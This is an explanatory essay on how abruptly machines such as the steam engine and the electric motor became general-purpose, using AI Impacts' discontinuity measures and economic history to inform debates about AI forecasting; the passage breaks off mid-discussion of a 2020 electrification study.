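# From special-purpose to general-purpose machines: how abrupt the historical transitions were, and what they say about AI

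## What makes a machine general-purpose, and how abruptness is measured

A special-purpose machine does one task or a small fixed set of tasks, while a general-purpose machine can do many different tasks without being rebuilt. Several kinds of machine began as special-purpose devices and later became general-purpose or were replaced by general-purpose ones. The steam engine started as a pump for draining mines, the microprocessor started as a part for a desk calculator, and for decades chess-playing AI programs could do nothing else.

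People who forecast the course of AI study these cases because of a particular worry. If generality tends to come suddenly, then artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, could follow narrow, single-task AI with little warning. On the website If Anyone Builds It, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall that AI at the level of ChatGPT looked decades away in 2021 and then suddenly arrived, and they doubt that anyone knows how much more warning there will be. Plans depend on the answer. As the research group AI Impacts points out in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, one party could arguably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else only if capability took a large jump, so preparing for that outcome makes sense to the extent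 that a jump is likely. (The group itself doubts that one is, and calls the question open.)

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent disputes about AI's future are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about how technology has changed and will change, more than disagreements about the technologies themselves. If they are right, it is worth getting the history right, which requires some definitions.

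### Degrees of generality

Hardly any machine is purely special-purpose or purely general-purpose. A toaster comes close to being purely special-purpose. An oven browns bread more slowly, but it can also roast a chicken. A power drill can make holes, drive screws and, with a wire brush attached, remove rust.

Factory engineers have names for different degrees of generality. *General RMS Characteristics Comparison with Dedicated and Flexible Systems* (Koren, 2006) compares three ways of machining metal parts. A dedicated line makes one part, such as a particular engine block. A reconfigurable system makes a family of similar parts, such as the cylinder heads for four-, six- and eight-cylinder engines. A flexible system uses computer-controlled machine tools to make any part that fits inside their working space.

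Where a machine falls on this scale depends on how people use it as well as on its design. The Jacquard loom of 1804, which wove patterns from punched cards, is often called one of the first programmable machines. But Sara Hooker notes in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that re-threading it was so expensive that weavers typically threaded it once, for a fixed set of inputs. They could change the pattern by changing the cards, but only within the limits of that threading.

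Machines are also general-purpose for different reasons. Some supply something that many tasks need, as an engine supplies turning force to mills, lathes, saws and pumps. The engine always does the same thing, and the machinery connected to it determines the task. Other machines accept attachments, as a tractor does when the farmer swaps a plough for a mower. Others follow instructions, so the same hardware does different work when somebody changes the program.

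The standard definition of an industrial robot requires it to be general in two ways. Under the international standard that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) quotes in *Industrial robots*, a robot must be "reprogrammable", meaning that users can change its motions without altering the mechanism, and "multipurpose", meaning that they can adapt it to a different application by altering it physically. According to IEEE's *Industrial robots*, reprogramming is what separates a robot from a single-purpose transfer machine. The standard's definition excludes the end effector, which is the gripper or welding torch at the tip of the arm, so the robot it describes is an arm that can't do anything useful until it has a tool and a program.

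The source of a machine's generality affects how fast that generality can grow. If a machine takes on new tasks through attachments, somebody has to design and make each one, so its range widens one attachment at a time. A machine that follows instructions can have all its hardware on the first day. People still have to write its programs one by one, but copying a program costs almost nothing.

### Scope, switching cost and the cost of generality

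Three quantities let us compare a steam engine with a microprocessor. Scope is the range of tasks a machine can do at a useful cost. This excludes tasks that a machine can do but is poorly suited to, such as driving a nail with a wrench. Switching cost is the time, money or skill needed to move the machine from one task to another. The cost of generality is how much slower, more expensive or less efficient the machine is than a special-purpose machine on the same task.

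In management research, the Institute for Manufacturing's *Flexibility Framework*, which draws on a 1994 article by David Upton, similarly splits flexibility into range, mobility and uniformity. Range is close to scope. Mobility is the ease of moving between tasks, so high mobility means low switching cost. Uniformity differs a little from the cost of generality because it compares one machine's performance across its own tasks, without comparing it to other machines. A perfectly uniform machine could still do every task worse than a machine specialised for that task.

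Koren and Shpitalni (2011), in *Design of Reconfigurable Manufacturing Systems*, observe that parts made on general-purpose machine tools are relatively expensive because the equipment is expensive and its output is low. The equipment is expensive because the builder does not know what the customer will make with it and so includes every function that somebody might want, much of which then sits idle. Output is low because the machine cuts with one tool at a time, while a station on a dedicated line uses several at once. In their example of sizing a factory, a plant that needs 500 parts a day, with 9.5 minutes of machining per part and 1,000 working minutes in the day, needs five machines. If a more general machine took twice as long over each part, the plant would need ten.

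The penalty also depends on how steady the work is. Koren cites a study of a car-components maker whose dedicated lines ran at 53% of capacity on average, partly because some products were just starting to sell and others were nearing the end of their sales. He estimates that a dedicated line is the cheapest choice if it always runs at 75% of capacity or more, ignoring changes of product. By those figures, the maker's lines were used too little to gain their expected cost advantage. The numbers are best taken as an illustration, because they come from one manufacturer and Koren was arguing that reconfigurable systems are better than both dedicated and flexible ones. He also reported that many firms that had bought flexible systems were unhappy with them.

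### General-purpose technologies

What economists call a "general-purpose technology" is a different concept from a general-purpose machine. It is a technology that most of an economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. The idea goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1992 paper *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995.

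*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a technology that is not general-purpose. Workplaces nearly everywhere adopted it, and productivity grew faster as they did, but the extra growth stopped once the market was saturated. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because factory owners reorganised their plants around electric power. The paper also includes a list of general-purpose technologies, adapted from the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar. Some of them, such as writing, iron, the domestication of plants and the factory system, are not machines. The list also includes the railway, although a locomotive does little besides pull trains. Conversely, a food processor with several blades is a general-purpose machine in a small way, but economists wouldn't count it as a general-purpose technology.

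The steam engine and the computer belong under both headings, and confusing the two does some harm in these cases. Historians of general-purpose technologies usually stress how slow they were. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, finds that frictions and barriers typically make the transformations they bring very gradual and staggered. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, likewise sees history as a sign that AI's full economic effect will take time. This is good evidence about how economies absorb a technology, but it doesn't show how quickly the machine itself became general.

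### Invention, improvement and adoption

A machine's history has at least three parts, and any of them can be abrupt while the others are gradual. Invention produces the first working machine of its kind, improvement then changes its cost or performance, and adoption spreads it among users.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides AI's progress along similar lines. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he treats large language models (the systems behind chatbots) as an invention, an AI code editor as a product that applies it, and individuals who make simple apps with AI as the product's early adopters. He sees a big gap between models and products. The right stage to watch depends on the concern. A government that fears a dangerous capability needs warning before the invention, or before improvement passes some threshold, while someone worried about jobs can wait and watch adoption.

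Performance and value for money also need to be measured separately, because the first can jump when the second does not. AI Impacts gives the hypothetical case of a gun that is a hundred times more useful if it fires at just over 500 metres per second than at just under. Gunmakers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so muzzle speed would jump while usefulness per dollar barely changed. The group offers this as theory and does not know how well the historical record supports it. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, since they brought an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram but no obvious one in cost-effectiveness.

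### Counting a jump in years

Comparing a jump in engines with a jump in chips requires a common unit, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* (2019) uses years. It defines a discontinuity as a jump above the past trend of some measure, and its size as how many years ahead of that trend the progress came.

The group's researchers start from a series of figures over time, such as the pounds of cotton one person can gin (clear of seeds) in a day. They decide what the trend was before the new figure, work out how many years of that trend the new gain represents, and subtract the years that really passed. For a trend that rises in a straight line:

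*discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past gain per year − years since the last value*

In the group's own example, progress had been running at two units a year, and the last value, from five years ago, was 600. A new machine now reaches 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Many technical measures grow by a constant percentage instead, which means that they double at regular intervals. For these exponential trends the sum runs on doublings:

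*discontinuity = log₂(new value ÷ last value) × past doubling time − years since the last value*

If a trend doubles every ten years and then jumps eightfold, the jump equals three doublings, or 30 years of progress at the earlier rate. The discontinuity is those 30 years minus the time since the last value. It is 29 years if the last value was a year old, and zero if it was 30 years old, because the old trend would have reached the new value by then.

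The size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on which of the two formulas is used. Suppose the measure had risen from 50 to 100 over ten years and then reached 800 a year later. Measured against a doubling trend, the discontinuity is the 29 years above. Measured against a straight line of five units a year, the gain of 700 equals 140 years of progress, and the discontinuity is 139 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large", so this jump is substantial by the first formula and large by the second. The difference is greater in a real case. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the steamship *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that steepens faster.

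The group's researchers handle this by judgment. They want at least two earlier figures before they measure anything, lean towards an exponential when the shape is ambiguous, and recognise a new, faster trend only from its third point. They reserve the word "robust" for jumps that clearly break with a well-established trend. They also have to choose what to measure, and a single machine can be measured in many ways. The measures AI Impacts lists for the cotton gin include the pounds ginned per minute in a laboratory, the pounds ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning and the number of gins in use. The number of gins in use tracks adoption, which doesn't necessarily change when the other measures do.

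### Quantities that start from zero

The straight-line formula fails when a quantity has always been zero, because it divides by the past rate of progress, which is also zero. For example, there were no Xootr scooters (a brand of kick scooter) until the first one was made, so on this measure that scooter represents infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts treats such cases separately, since every quantity that starts at zero and later grows must have a first increase.

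This exclusion matters more for general-purpose machines than for most others, because the first machine of a general kind often introduces a new quantity to measure. AI Impacts faced this problem with AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method. The group had heard the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability of one system to play a variety of games. It had not investigated the claim, but it questioned whether anyone had previously cared enough about that ability to work on it.

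A general machine might arrive with a jump that the formula cannot register, a possibility AI Impacts calls "starting high". The first aeroplane did not fly far or fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and no series of albatross-sized aircraft led up to it. AI Impacts argues that if the new quantity were important, some broader, older quantity should jump too. For example, if an AI had a new trait that could revolutionise the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit should also jump.

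That reply works well for a machine that is useful from the start, but less well for one that does many things badly. Where generality greatly reduces performance, the first general machine may be worse than special-purpose machines at every task they already do. The older measures will then show no jump, even though the range of tasks one machine can do has just grown sharply. AI Impacts grants that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures. A fair test therefore needs the date and scope of the first general machine as well as the older data series it joined. The first steam engine could not be compared with earlier steam engines, but mine owners had long paid for horses and water wheels to drain their shafts, so it can be compared with those on the price of pumping water.

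## The steam engine, from mine pump to factory drive

By the late seventeenth century, flooding was a serious obstacle to British mining, and the first steam engines were built to remove the water. Horses could work pumps, but attempts to raise water with more than 16 of them ran into technical problems that could not be overcome (Bottomley 2024, *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*).

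Thomas Savery's pump of 1698 had no piston. Its operator filled a closed vessel with steam and then poured cold water over the outside, which condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed water up a pipe into the vessel. *The early development of the steam engine* (Frenken and Nuvolari, 2003) puts the limit of this lift at about 20 feet, which was little use in a deep mine. The pump also burned a great deal of coal, because each cycle chilled the vessel and the next had to heat it again.

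Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 removed the limit on depth. Newcomen put a piston in a cylinder and hung it from one end of a rocking beam, with the pump rods on the other. Steam filled the cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down, which pulled the rods up. To reach deeper water, a mine owner only had to make the rods longer. The engine still wasted fuel, because each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to reheat it. According to Bottomley, it therefore paid only where fuel was almost free, as at a coal mine, or where the ore was valuable enough to cover the coal bill, as in the tin and copper mines of Cornwall.

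An engine of this kind does work in only one direction. The piston pulls its end of the beam down, and then the weight of the pump rods pulls the beam back for the next stroke. This works well for a pump, because the load can rise in jerks and it hardly matters if one stroke is slower than the last. But a spinning machine needs a shaft that turns continuously in one direction at a nearly constant speed. If the speed wavers, the thread comes out uneven or snaps.

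### Turning machinery by pumping water

Factories could work around this without changing the engine. CCCOnline's *Steam Power*, an online textbook chapter, describes factories that used a Newcomen engine to fill a reservoir above a waterwheel. Water from the reservoir turned the wheel, which drove the machinery, and the engine pumped the same water back up. The stored water kept the wheel turning steadily despite the engine's jerky motion. Steam could then drive anything that a waterwheel could, in places with no suitable stream.

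It is not certain when steam engines were first used to return water to waterwheels. Frenken and Nuvolari's list of designs dates the first "water-returning" engine to 1731, but elsewhere in the paper they treat every Newcomen engine before 1760 as an ordinary pumping engine. By about 1775, according to The Hopkin Thomas Project, several engines were returning water to wheels that blew furnaces or drove mills.

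Using an engine to pump water back over a wheel wasted energy. The Newcomen engine was already inefficient, and the wheel lost part of the energy the engine delivered. If a wheel passed on two-thirds of the energy in the falling water, for example, the mill would need 50% more coal than it would with a loss-free connection to the same engine. Some owners accepted this loss. Frenken and Nuvolari count 89 water-returning engines from 1760 to 1800, and the Newcomen ones were unusually common in metal-working and textiles. Well into the nineteenth century, many engineers believed that a waterwheel gave a steadier drive than the rotary engines James Watt had designed to replace it.

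### Watt's condenser and the devices of the 1780s

Watt first worked on reducing wasted fuel. In the engine he patented in 1769, the steam condensed in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. Science Museum Group's *Rotative Steam Engine by Boulton and Watt, 1788* puts its fuel consumption at under a third of a Newcomen-type engine's. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives a smaller improvement, from about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower to 12.5. (Crafts's text gives these amounts per year, but they only make sense per hour.) Part of the difference may come from which Newcomen engine was used for comparison, since their fuel consumption also varied. Kitsikopoulos (2017), in *British engineering skills in the age of steam*, used a large set of fuel records to trace engineering skill through the century and found that it improved unevenly.

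With the condenser alone, the steam engine was still a pump. The condenser made pumping affordable where coal was expensive, above all in Cornwall, and Watt's pumping engines also became common at waterworks and canals. They had much less of an advantage on the coalfields. A Newcomen engine cost 75 to 95% as much as a Watt engine of the same power, was cheaper to maintain, and did not need such an accurately bored cylinder. In 1827 the engineer John Farey, quoted by Frenken and Nuvolari, found Newcomen engines still "universally employed" for pumping at coal mines.

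Watt's business partner, Matthew Boulton, wanted engines that could drive mill machinery, but they had competitors. In 1780 James Pickard patented the use of a crank and flywheel on a Newcomen engine. The crank turned the beam's rocking into rotation, and the heavy flywheel's momentum kept the shaft turning during the part of each cycle when the piston did no work. Pickard's patent kept Watt from using the crank, so Watt devised the "sun and planet" gear, in which a toothed wheel on the end of a rod travels around a second toothed wheel on the shaft and turns it. Boulton pressed him to hurry. In a letter printed in Smiles's *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, Boulton argued for hiring workmen to carry out Watt's designs as a way of "keeping the start that we now have of all others".

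Three more devices followed, and they depended on one another. (The dates here are from the guide to the archive collection *Industrial Revolution*, which puts the sun and planet patent in 1781.) The double-acting engine of 1782 let steam in on each side of the piston alternately, so that the piston drove the shaft on both strokes. This made the motion more even, but the piston now had to push the beam up as well as pull it down. Earlier engines joined the piston to the beam with a chain, which could only pull. A stiff rod could do both, but it had to move in a straight line while the end of the beam swung through an arc. The parallel motion of 1784, a set of jointed bars, connected the rod to the beam in a way that allowed both movements. In 1788 Watt added the governor, a pair of weights that the engine spins. If the engine speeds up, the weights fly outwards and partly close the steam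 valve, so the speed stays roughly constant when somebody connects or disconnects a machine.

Which trades could use a steam engine depended on how smoothly it ran. Farey thought that Newcomen engines with a crank did "tolerably well" at hauling coal out of mines, grinding corn and crushing seeds. Cotton spinning needed much smoother motion, and Watt's double-acting engine at first took nearly all of that market. Rival makers then built Newcomen engines with two cylinders that pulled alternately on one crank, and won some of the market back.

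### What the engines were used for

Most of what historians know about eighteenth-century engines is based on a survey that John Kanefsky and J. Robey published in 1980. Bottomley reports their estimate that Britain built about 2,500 steam engines during the century. Frenken and Nuvolari worked from an updated list of 2,279, which includes 1,369 engines of known design from 1760 to 1800. The list counts some engines twice because their owners moved them, and it misses many small ones.

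| Design | Engines, 1760–1800 |
|---|---|
| Newcomen, pumping | 630 |
| Newcomen, returning water to a wheel | 76 |
| Newcomen, rotary | 138 |
| Watt, pumping | 152 |
| Watt, returning water to a wheel | 13 |
| Watt, rotary | 316 |
| Other designs | 44 |

By these figures, about 40% of the engines turned machinery, directly or through a wheel. Two-thirds of Watt's engines were rotary. Grace's Guide dates the first of these to 1783, at John Wilkinson's Bradley ironworks, and adds that by 1800 Boulton and Watt sold far more rotary engines than pumping engines each year, although the rotary ones were less powerful. But 214 of the 543 Newcomen and Watt engines in the table that turned machinery were Newcomen engines, so Watt's share of the credit is smaller than the usual story suggests.

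Mines still took 57% of all engines, and coal mines alone took 45%. Cotton accounted for 140 engines and metal-working for 135. Most of the rest went to breweries and other food businesses, waterworks, canals and the wool trade.

### Steam against water

For decades after the rotary engine appeared, most British machinery continued to run on water. Crafts takes the following totals from Kanefsky's doctoral thesis.

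| Horsepower in Britain | 1760 | 1800 | 1830 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 5,000 | 35,000 | 160,000 | 2,060,000 |
| Water | 70,000 | 120,000 | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Wind | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Steam power only caught up with water power in 1830, some sixty years after Watt's first patent, and water power kept growing even then. One reason was that steam stayed expensive. In a cotton district such as Manchester, one steam horsepower cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £13.40 by 1850 and £8 by 1870, as engineers learned to use steam at high pressure. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* finds that water remained the cheapest source of power throughout the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, though the difference became trivial once compound engines, which use the same steam in more than one cylinder,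 reached their best performance.

Steam power cost more than water power, but Bottomley argues that people bought steam engines because in many places water could not do the job. A good waterwheel gave about 40 horsepower, needed a river with enough fall, and took up a stretch of bank that nobody else could use. Ipswich had three tidal mills by 1800 and no room for more, yet by 1870 a single firm there had 500 horsepower of steam. When the small town of Bury St Edmunds wanted a water supply in 1858, its advisers reported that the river could not raise the water, so the town used an engine of about 8 horsepower. Part of steam's generality in these cases was that the same engine could work wherever people could deliver coal.

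Bottomley also thinks the standard totals are too low. The government's factory returns recorded 1,792 horsepower of steam in use in Suffolk in 1870, but his census of engines found nearly three times as much, from 305 engines. Scaled up to the United Kingdom, his figures imply about 3.3 million horsepower of steam capacity, 60% above Kanefsky's estimate. Much of the increase comes from assuming that inspectors missed factory engines at the same rate everywhere as they did in Suffolk, a farming county, so the national figure is much less certain than the local one.

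His evidence does not show early adoption, though. He can document only 16 engines in Suffolk as late as 1837. From then until 1870 the county's steam power doubled every six or seven years. He links this change to cheaper coal deliveries by coastal ship and points out that it came before high-pressure engines were common in industry.

### When steam raised productivity

Economists count steam as a general-purpose technology, and Crafts estimates how much it added to growth. He separates the effect of each worker having more engine power from the effect of that power becoming cheaper. He calculates the second effect by multiplying the fall in cost by the amount of power in use. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4 in constant prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output, which is about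 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over the forty years.

Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. The contribution rose to 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870, when railways supplied more than two-thirds of it. Stationary engines, the kind that drove factories, added at most 0.14 points, and only after 1870. The published version of the study, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

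The early figures are so small largely because Britain had so little steam power. In 1830, all its steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Kishtainy, who brings Crafts's result into the current debate about AI, gives the related reason that the first trades to use steam were a small fraction of the economy.

Bottomley objects that such calculations assume another power source could always have replaced steam at a higher price. This is a strong objection to the historian Nick von Tunzelmann's earlier estimate that doing without steam in 1800 would have cost only 0.2% of national income. It is weaker against Crafts, who calculates savings by comparing newer engines with older ones. Crafts's horsepower totals are a bigger weakness, and he leaves out indirect benefits, such as the gains from concentrating industry in cities. Correcting the totals or including those benefits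 would probably raise the figures most for the middle and later nineteenth century, so the peak would still come well after Watt's lifetime.

### A jump in the 1780s, or a century of steps

The best evidence for a jump is the range of trades that bought engines. Frenken and Nuvolari measure it with entropy, a statistic that rises as engines spread more evenly over more sectors:

*entropy = −Σ p × ln p*

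Here *p* is each sector's share of the engines erected in a given year. The measure is zero if every engine goes to one sector, 0.69 if the engines are split equally between two sectors, and about 2.2 if they are split equally among nine. Until the early 1770s, only mines and metal-works appear in the data. The measure then climbs through the 1770s and 1780s and levels off in the late 1780s. This was a rapid change, given that the Newcomen engine had done little except pump for the previous sixty years.

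More than one machine contributed to the climb, however. It began before Watt offered a rotary engine, and part of it came from waterworks and canals, which needed pumps. The measure also tracks the trades that bought steam engines of any design, so it can rise because makers offered more kinds of engine, even if no single engine became more versatile. Frenken and Nuvolari compare the process to the formation of species. In their account, different designs came to serve different trades, and the Watt engine opened new uses without replacing the Newcomen engine in its old ones.

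Other measures show no sign of a break. By Crafts's totals, steam horsepower doubled about every 14 years from 1760 to 1800, and at almost the same rate from 1800 to 1830, when rotary engines were well established. The condenser sharply improved fuel economy, but it came before rotary drive, and Crafts gives no series of earlier figures to show how many years of progress the improvement represented. His cost figures are for 1760 and 1800, too far apart in time to show whether costs jumped in between.

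The evidence fits a series of steps better than a single jump, though several of the steps came close together, between about 1775 and 1790. Steam engines could already drive machinery before then, by pumping water to turn a waterwheel. The inventions of the 1780s removed the need for the wheel, which made it much cheaper to use steam for different kinds of machinery. They also made the motion smooth enough for more delicate work, though not always. Frenken and Nuvolari cite many textile mills where Watt's rotary engines performed worse than the older combination of engine and waterwheel.

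The steam engine's range of uses kept growing after 1790. Around 1800 Richard Trevithick built high-pressure engines with no condenser or beam. Nuvolari, in *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*, reports that they burned about 25% more coal than Watt's, but they were cheap and compact. Smaller engines made it practical to power vehicles with steam, and the first major railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. High-pressure engines became economic for textile mills only in the 1840s, with a better boiler. The American Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, had more sophisticated valves that gave factories a more uniform flow of power.

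## The electric motor in factories and homes

Inventors tried electric motors on many kinds of jobs within a few years of building the first ones. Thomas Davenport, a Vermont blacksmith, received the first patent for an electric motor in 1837. According to Edison Tech Center's *Thomas Davenport*, he worked on using his motors for weaving silk, milling lumber, grinding sugar, ploughing and printing, and he built an electric piano. Nearly all of these jobs need little more than a turning shaft, so the motor was general-purpose for the same reason as a rotary steam engine.

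Davenport's patented design had four electromagnets on a shaft, inside a ring of fixed magnets. Current magnetized each electromagnet, and the fixed magnets attracted it. As it drew level with them, a rotating switch called a commutator reversed the current, so the fixed magnets repelled it and the shaft kept turning.

Moritz Jacobi, a Prussian who moved to Russia, built stronger motors. His first, in 1834, delivered about 15 watts. According to the figures in Doppelbauer's *The invention of the electric motor 1800-1854*, that was three times the output of an improved motor Davenport showed three years later. In 1838 Jacobi put a motor of perhaps 300 watts into a paddle boat on the River Neva. The boat carried about a dozen people at 2.5 kilometres an hour and needed 200 kilograms of batteries.

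Both men failed because their batteries were too expensive. The batteries used up zinc, which cost far more than coal, and the German patent office, DPMA, names their high manufacturing cost as the biggest problem of powerful electric motors. Doppelbauer cites an 1850 estimate by R. Hunt that battery power cost 25 times as much as steam power even under the best conditions. Devine (1983) reports in *From Shafts to Wires* that around 1900 fuel usually made up between 0.5% and 3% of a factory's production costs. Paying 25 times as much for energy would have raised such a factory's total costs by between 12% and 72%. The motor of 1840 could do many tasks, but hardly any of them economically.

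### Generators and central stations

A motor uses current to turn a shaft, and a generator is a motor run backwards, using a turning shaft to make current. The physicist Emil Lenz set out this principle in 1833, and in 1838 he described running a generator as a motor. In Doppelbauer's account, the modern direct-current motor descends from generators, and the motors of Jacobi and Davenport were a dead end. Edison Tech Center credits Davenport with influencing later inventors such as Thomas Edison. Doppelbauer's case is more specific, because he names generator parts that were later used in motors, including the improved coil-carrying cores that Werner Siemens's firm developed in 1856 and 1872.

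Generators let motors run on power from coal or falling water instead of zinc batteries. A steam engine often still drove the generator, but it could now be in another building or another part of town.

Edison began selling electric power from a central station in 1882, and Devine thinks a manufacturer probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Most motors then delivered less than one horsepower. In 1885 Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, introduced reliable larger motors, and by late 1886 about 250 of them were running in American cities. Edison's company encouraged their use because its customers wanted light in the evening, which left its generators mostly idle during the day.

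Streetcars were among the first large uses of electric motors. In 1888 Sprague electrified the streetcar system of Richmond, Virginia. Each car drew current from an overhead wire, and motors under the floor turned the axles through gears, so one power station could move dozens of cars. For years afterwards, power companies in many places sold more electricity for streetcars and street lighting than to factories. In 1889 electric motors in American manufacturing totaled little more than 15,000 horsepower, which by Devine's figures was about 0.3% of the power available to drive factory machinery. Over a quarter of the motors' horsepower was in printing and publishing.

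### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

In most nineteenth-century factories, one steam engine or waterwheel drove all the machines. It turned a line shaft, an iron or steel rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts from the line shaft turned shorter shafts, and belts from those turned the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, whatever order the work went in. An operator could stop one machine by shifting its belt to an idle pulley, but running even one machine meant turning all the shafting. Devine gathered estimates that turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the line shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

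The first factories to install large motors usually kept this system and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the mill's shafts. The owners got cheaper power from a dam upriver, but the layout and the friction inside the mill changed little.

Group drive, which manufacturers took up during the 1890s, gave each set of machines its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. Shorter shafts wasted less power, and a manager could shut down one shop while the others worked, although running one machine still meant turning the shaft for its group. Devine puts the typical saving from group drive at 20 to 25% of the coal. The short shafts could also point in any direction, so architects no longer had to design long, straight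 buildings. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main block, which would have been very awkward to power with belts.

Unit drive put a motor on every machine and removed the shafting altogether. A machine then used power only while it was running, and a broken motor stopped only that machine. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. With the ceiling clear, overhead cranes could carry heavy pieces to any part of the floor, and more light reached the workers. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

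The drawback of unit drive was the number and size of the motors it required. Suppose ten machines each need 5 horsepower at peak load but average less than 1. They rarely peak together, so a single 10-horsepower motor might drive the group. With unit drive, each machine needs its own 5-horsepower motor, for a total of 50 horsepower. Devine reports that unit drive in practice required five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. This was the main reason most engineers in the 1890s advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines.

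Manufacturers who adopted electric drive found that the power bill mattered less than they had expected. S. M. Vauclain, who ran the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have chosen electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Those reports came from enthusiasts at technical meetings, so they probably describe the better results.

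Unit drive also depended on changes to the machines. Toolmakers had designed lathes and drills for belts, and as late as 1928 a textbook described building the motor in as only a "trend". The type of motor also mattered. Direct-current motors could run at a wide range of speeds. Alternating-current motors, which Westinghouse began selling in 1892, were smaller, simpler and cheaper, but ran efficiently at only one speed. They prevailed despite this limitation, partly because factories were buying more special-purpose machine tools, which needed little variation in speed. Devine leaves open whether cheap single-speed motors encouraged that specialisation or resulted from it.

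### Forty years to electrify, then a surge

Devine's figures show how slowly motors first spread through American factories, and how productivity moved over the same years.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
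| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The shares include motors in every arrangement, even those that turned old line shafts. Nobody collected comprehensive figures for unit drive. Devine infers from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

Output per hour rose by 72% between 1919 and 1929. Over the previous forty years it had grown by about 1.6% a year, and at that pace the gain of the 1920s would have taken 35 years. By AI Impacts' formula, the 1929 figure was therefore about 25 years ahead of trend, which would make it a substantial discontinuity. But the gain was spread over a decade, it began more than thirty years after the first motors entered factories, and no new kind of motor caused it.

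The economist Paul David made this lag famous in 1990 with his article "The Dynamo and the Computer". American businesses had bought many computers with little effect on the productivity statistics, and David argued that electricity had looked just as disappointing in 1900. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats two of his figures: about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

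In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute the delay mainly to old factories. A plant built around shafts and belts might have decades of use left, so its owner had little reason to scrap it. Owners often added motors to their existing equipment, which gave them only part of the benefit. Electricity was also expensive until utilities built large power stations and linked them, and its price fell substantially in real terms only after about 1914. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built new factories designed around unit drive. Productivity growth then accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

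A change in the labor market was another common cause. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the war, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. David and Wright think that this pushed employers to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer, and that these new practices and electrification reinforced each other. That makes it hard to say how much of the surge the motor caused.

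### Was reorganising the factory really the bottleneck?

Several economists have since challenged David's explanation. Goldfarb (2005), in *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, studied urban transit, printing and papermaking, and found that adoption took a long time because motors were hard to apply to each job. Once engineers had a workable solution, the industry generally electrified quickly. On this view, many factory owners who seemed slow to adopt the motor were waiting for one that could do their work.

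Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) offer a more direct challenge in *Powering Up Productivity*. They suspected that electricity had been too expensive in most places. Early hydroelectric plants sold cheap power but could not send it far. If price was the obstacle, industries that used a lot of power should have gained a productivity lead first in counties near those plants. So they compared the gap in productivity growth between these and other industries in counties within 70 kilometres of a plant with the same gap in counties farther away. This method cancels out anything that helped a whole county or a whole industry.

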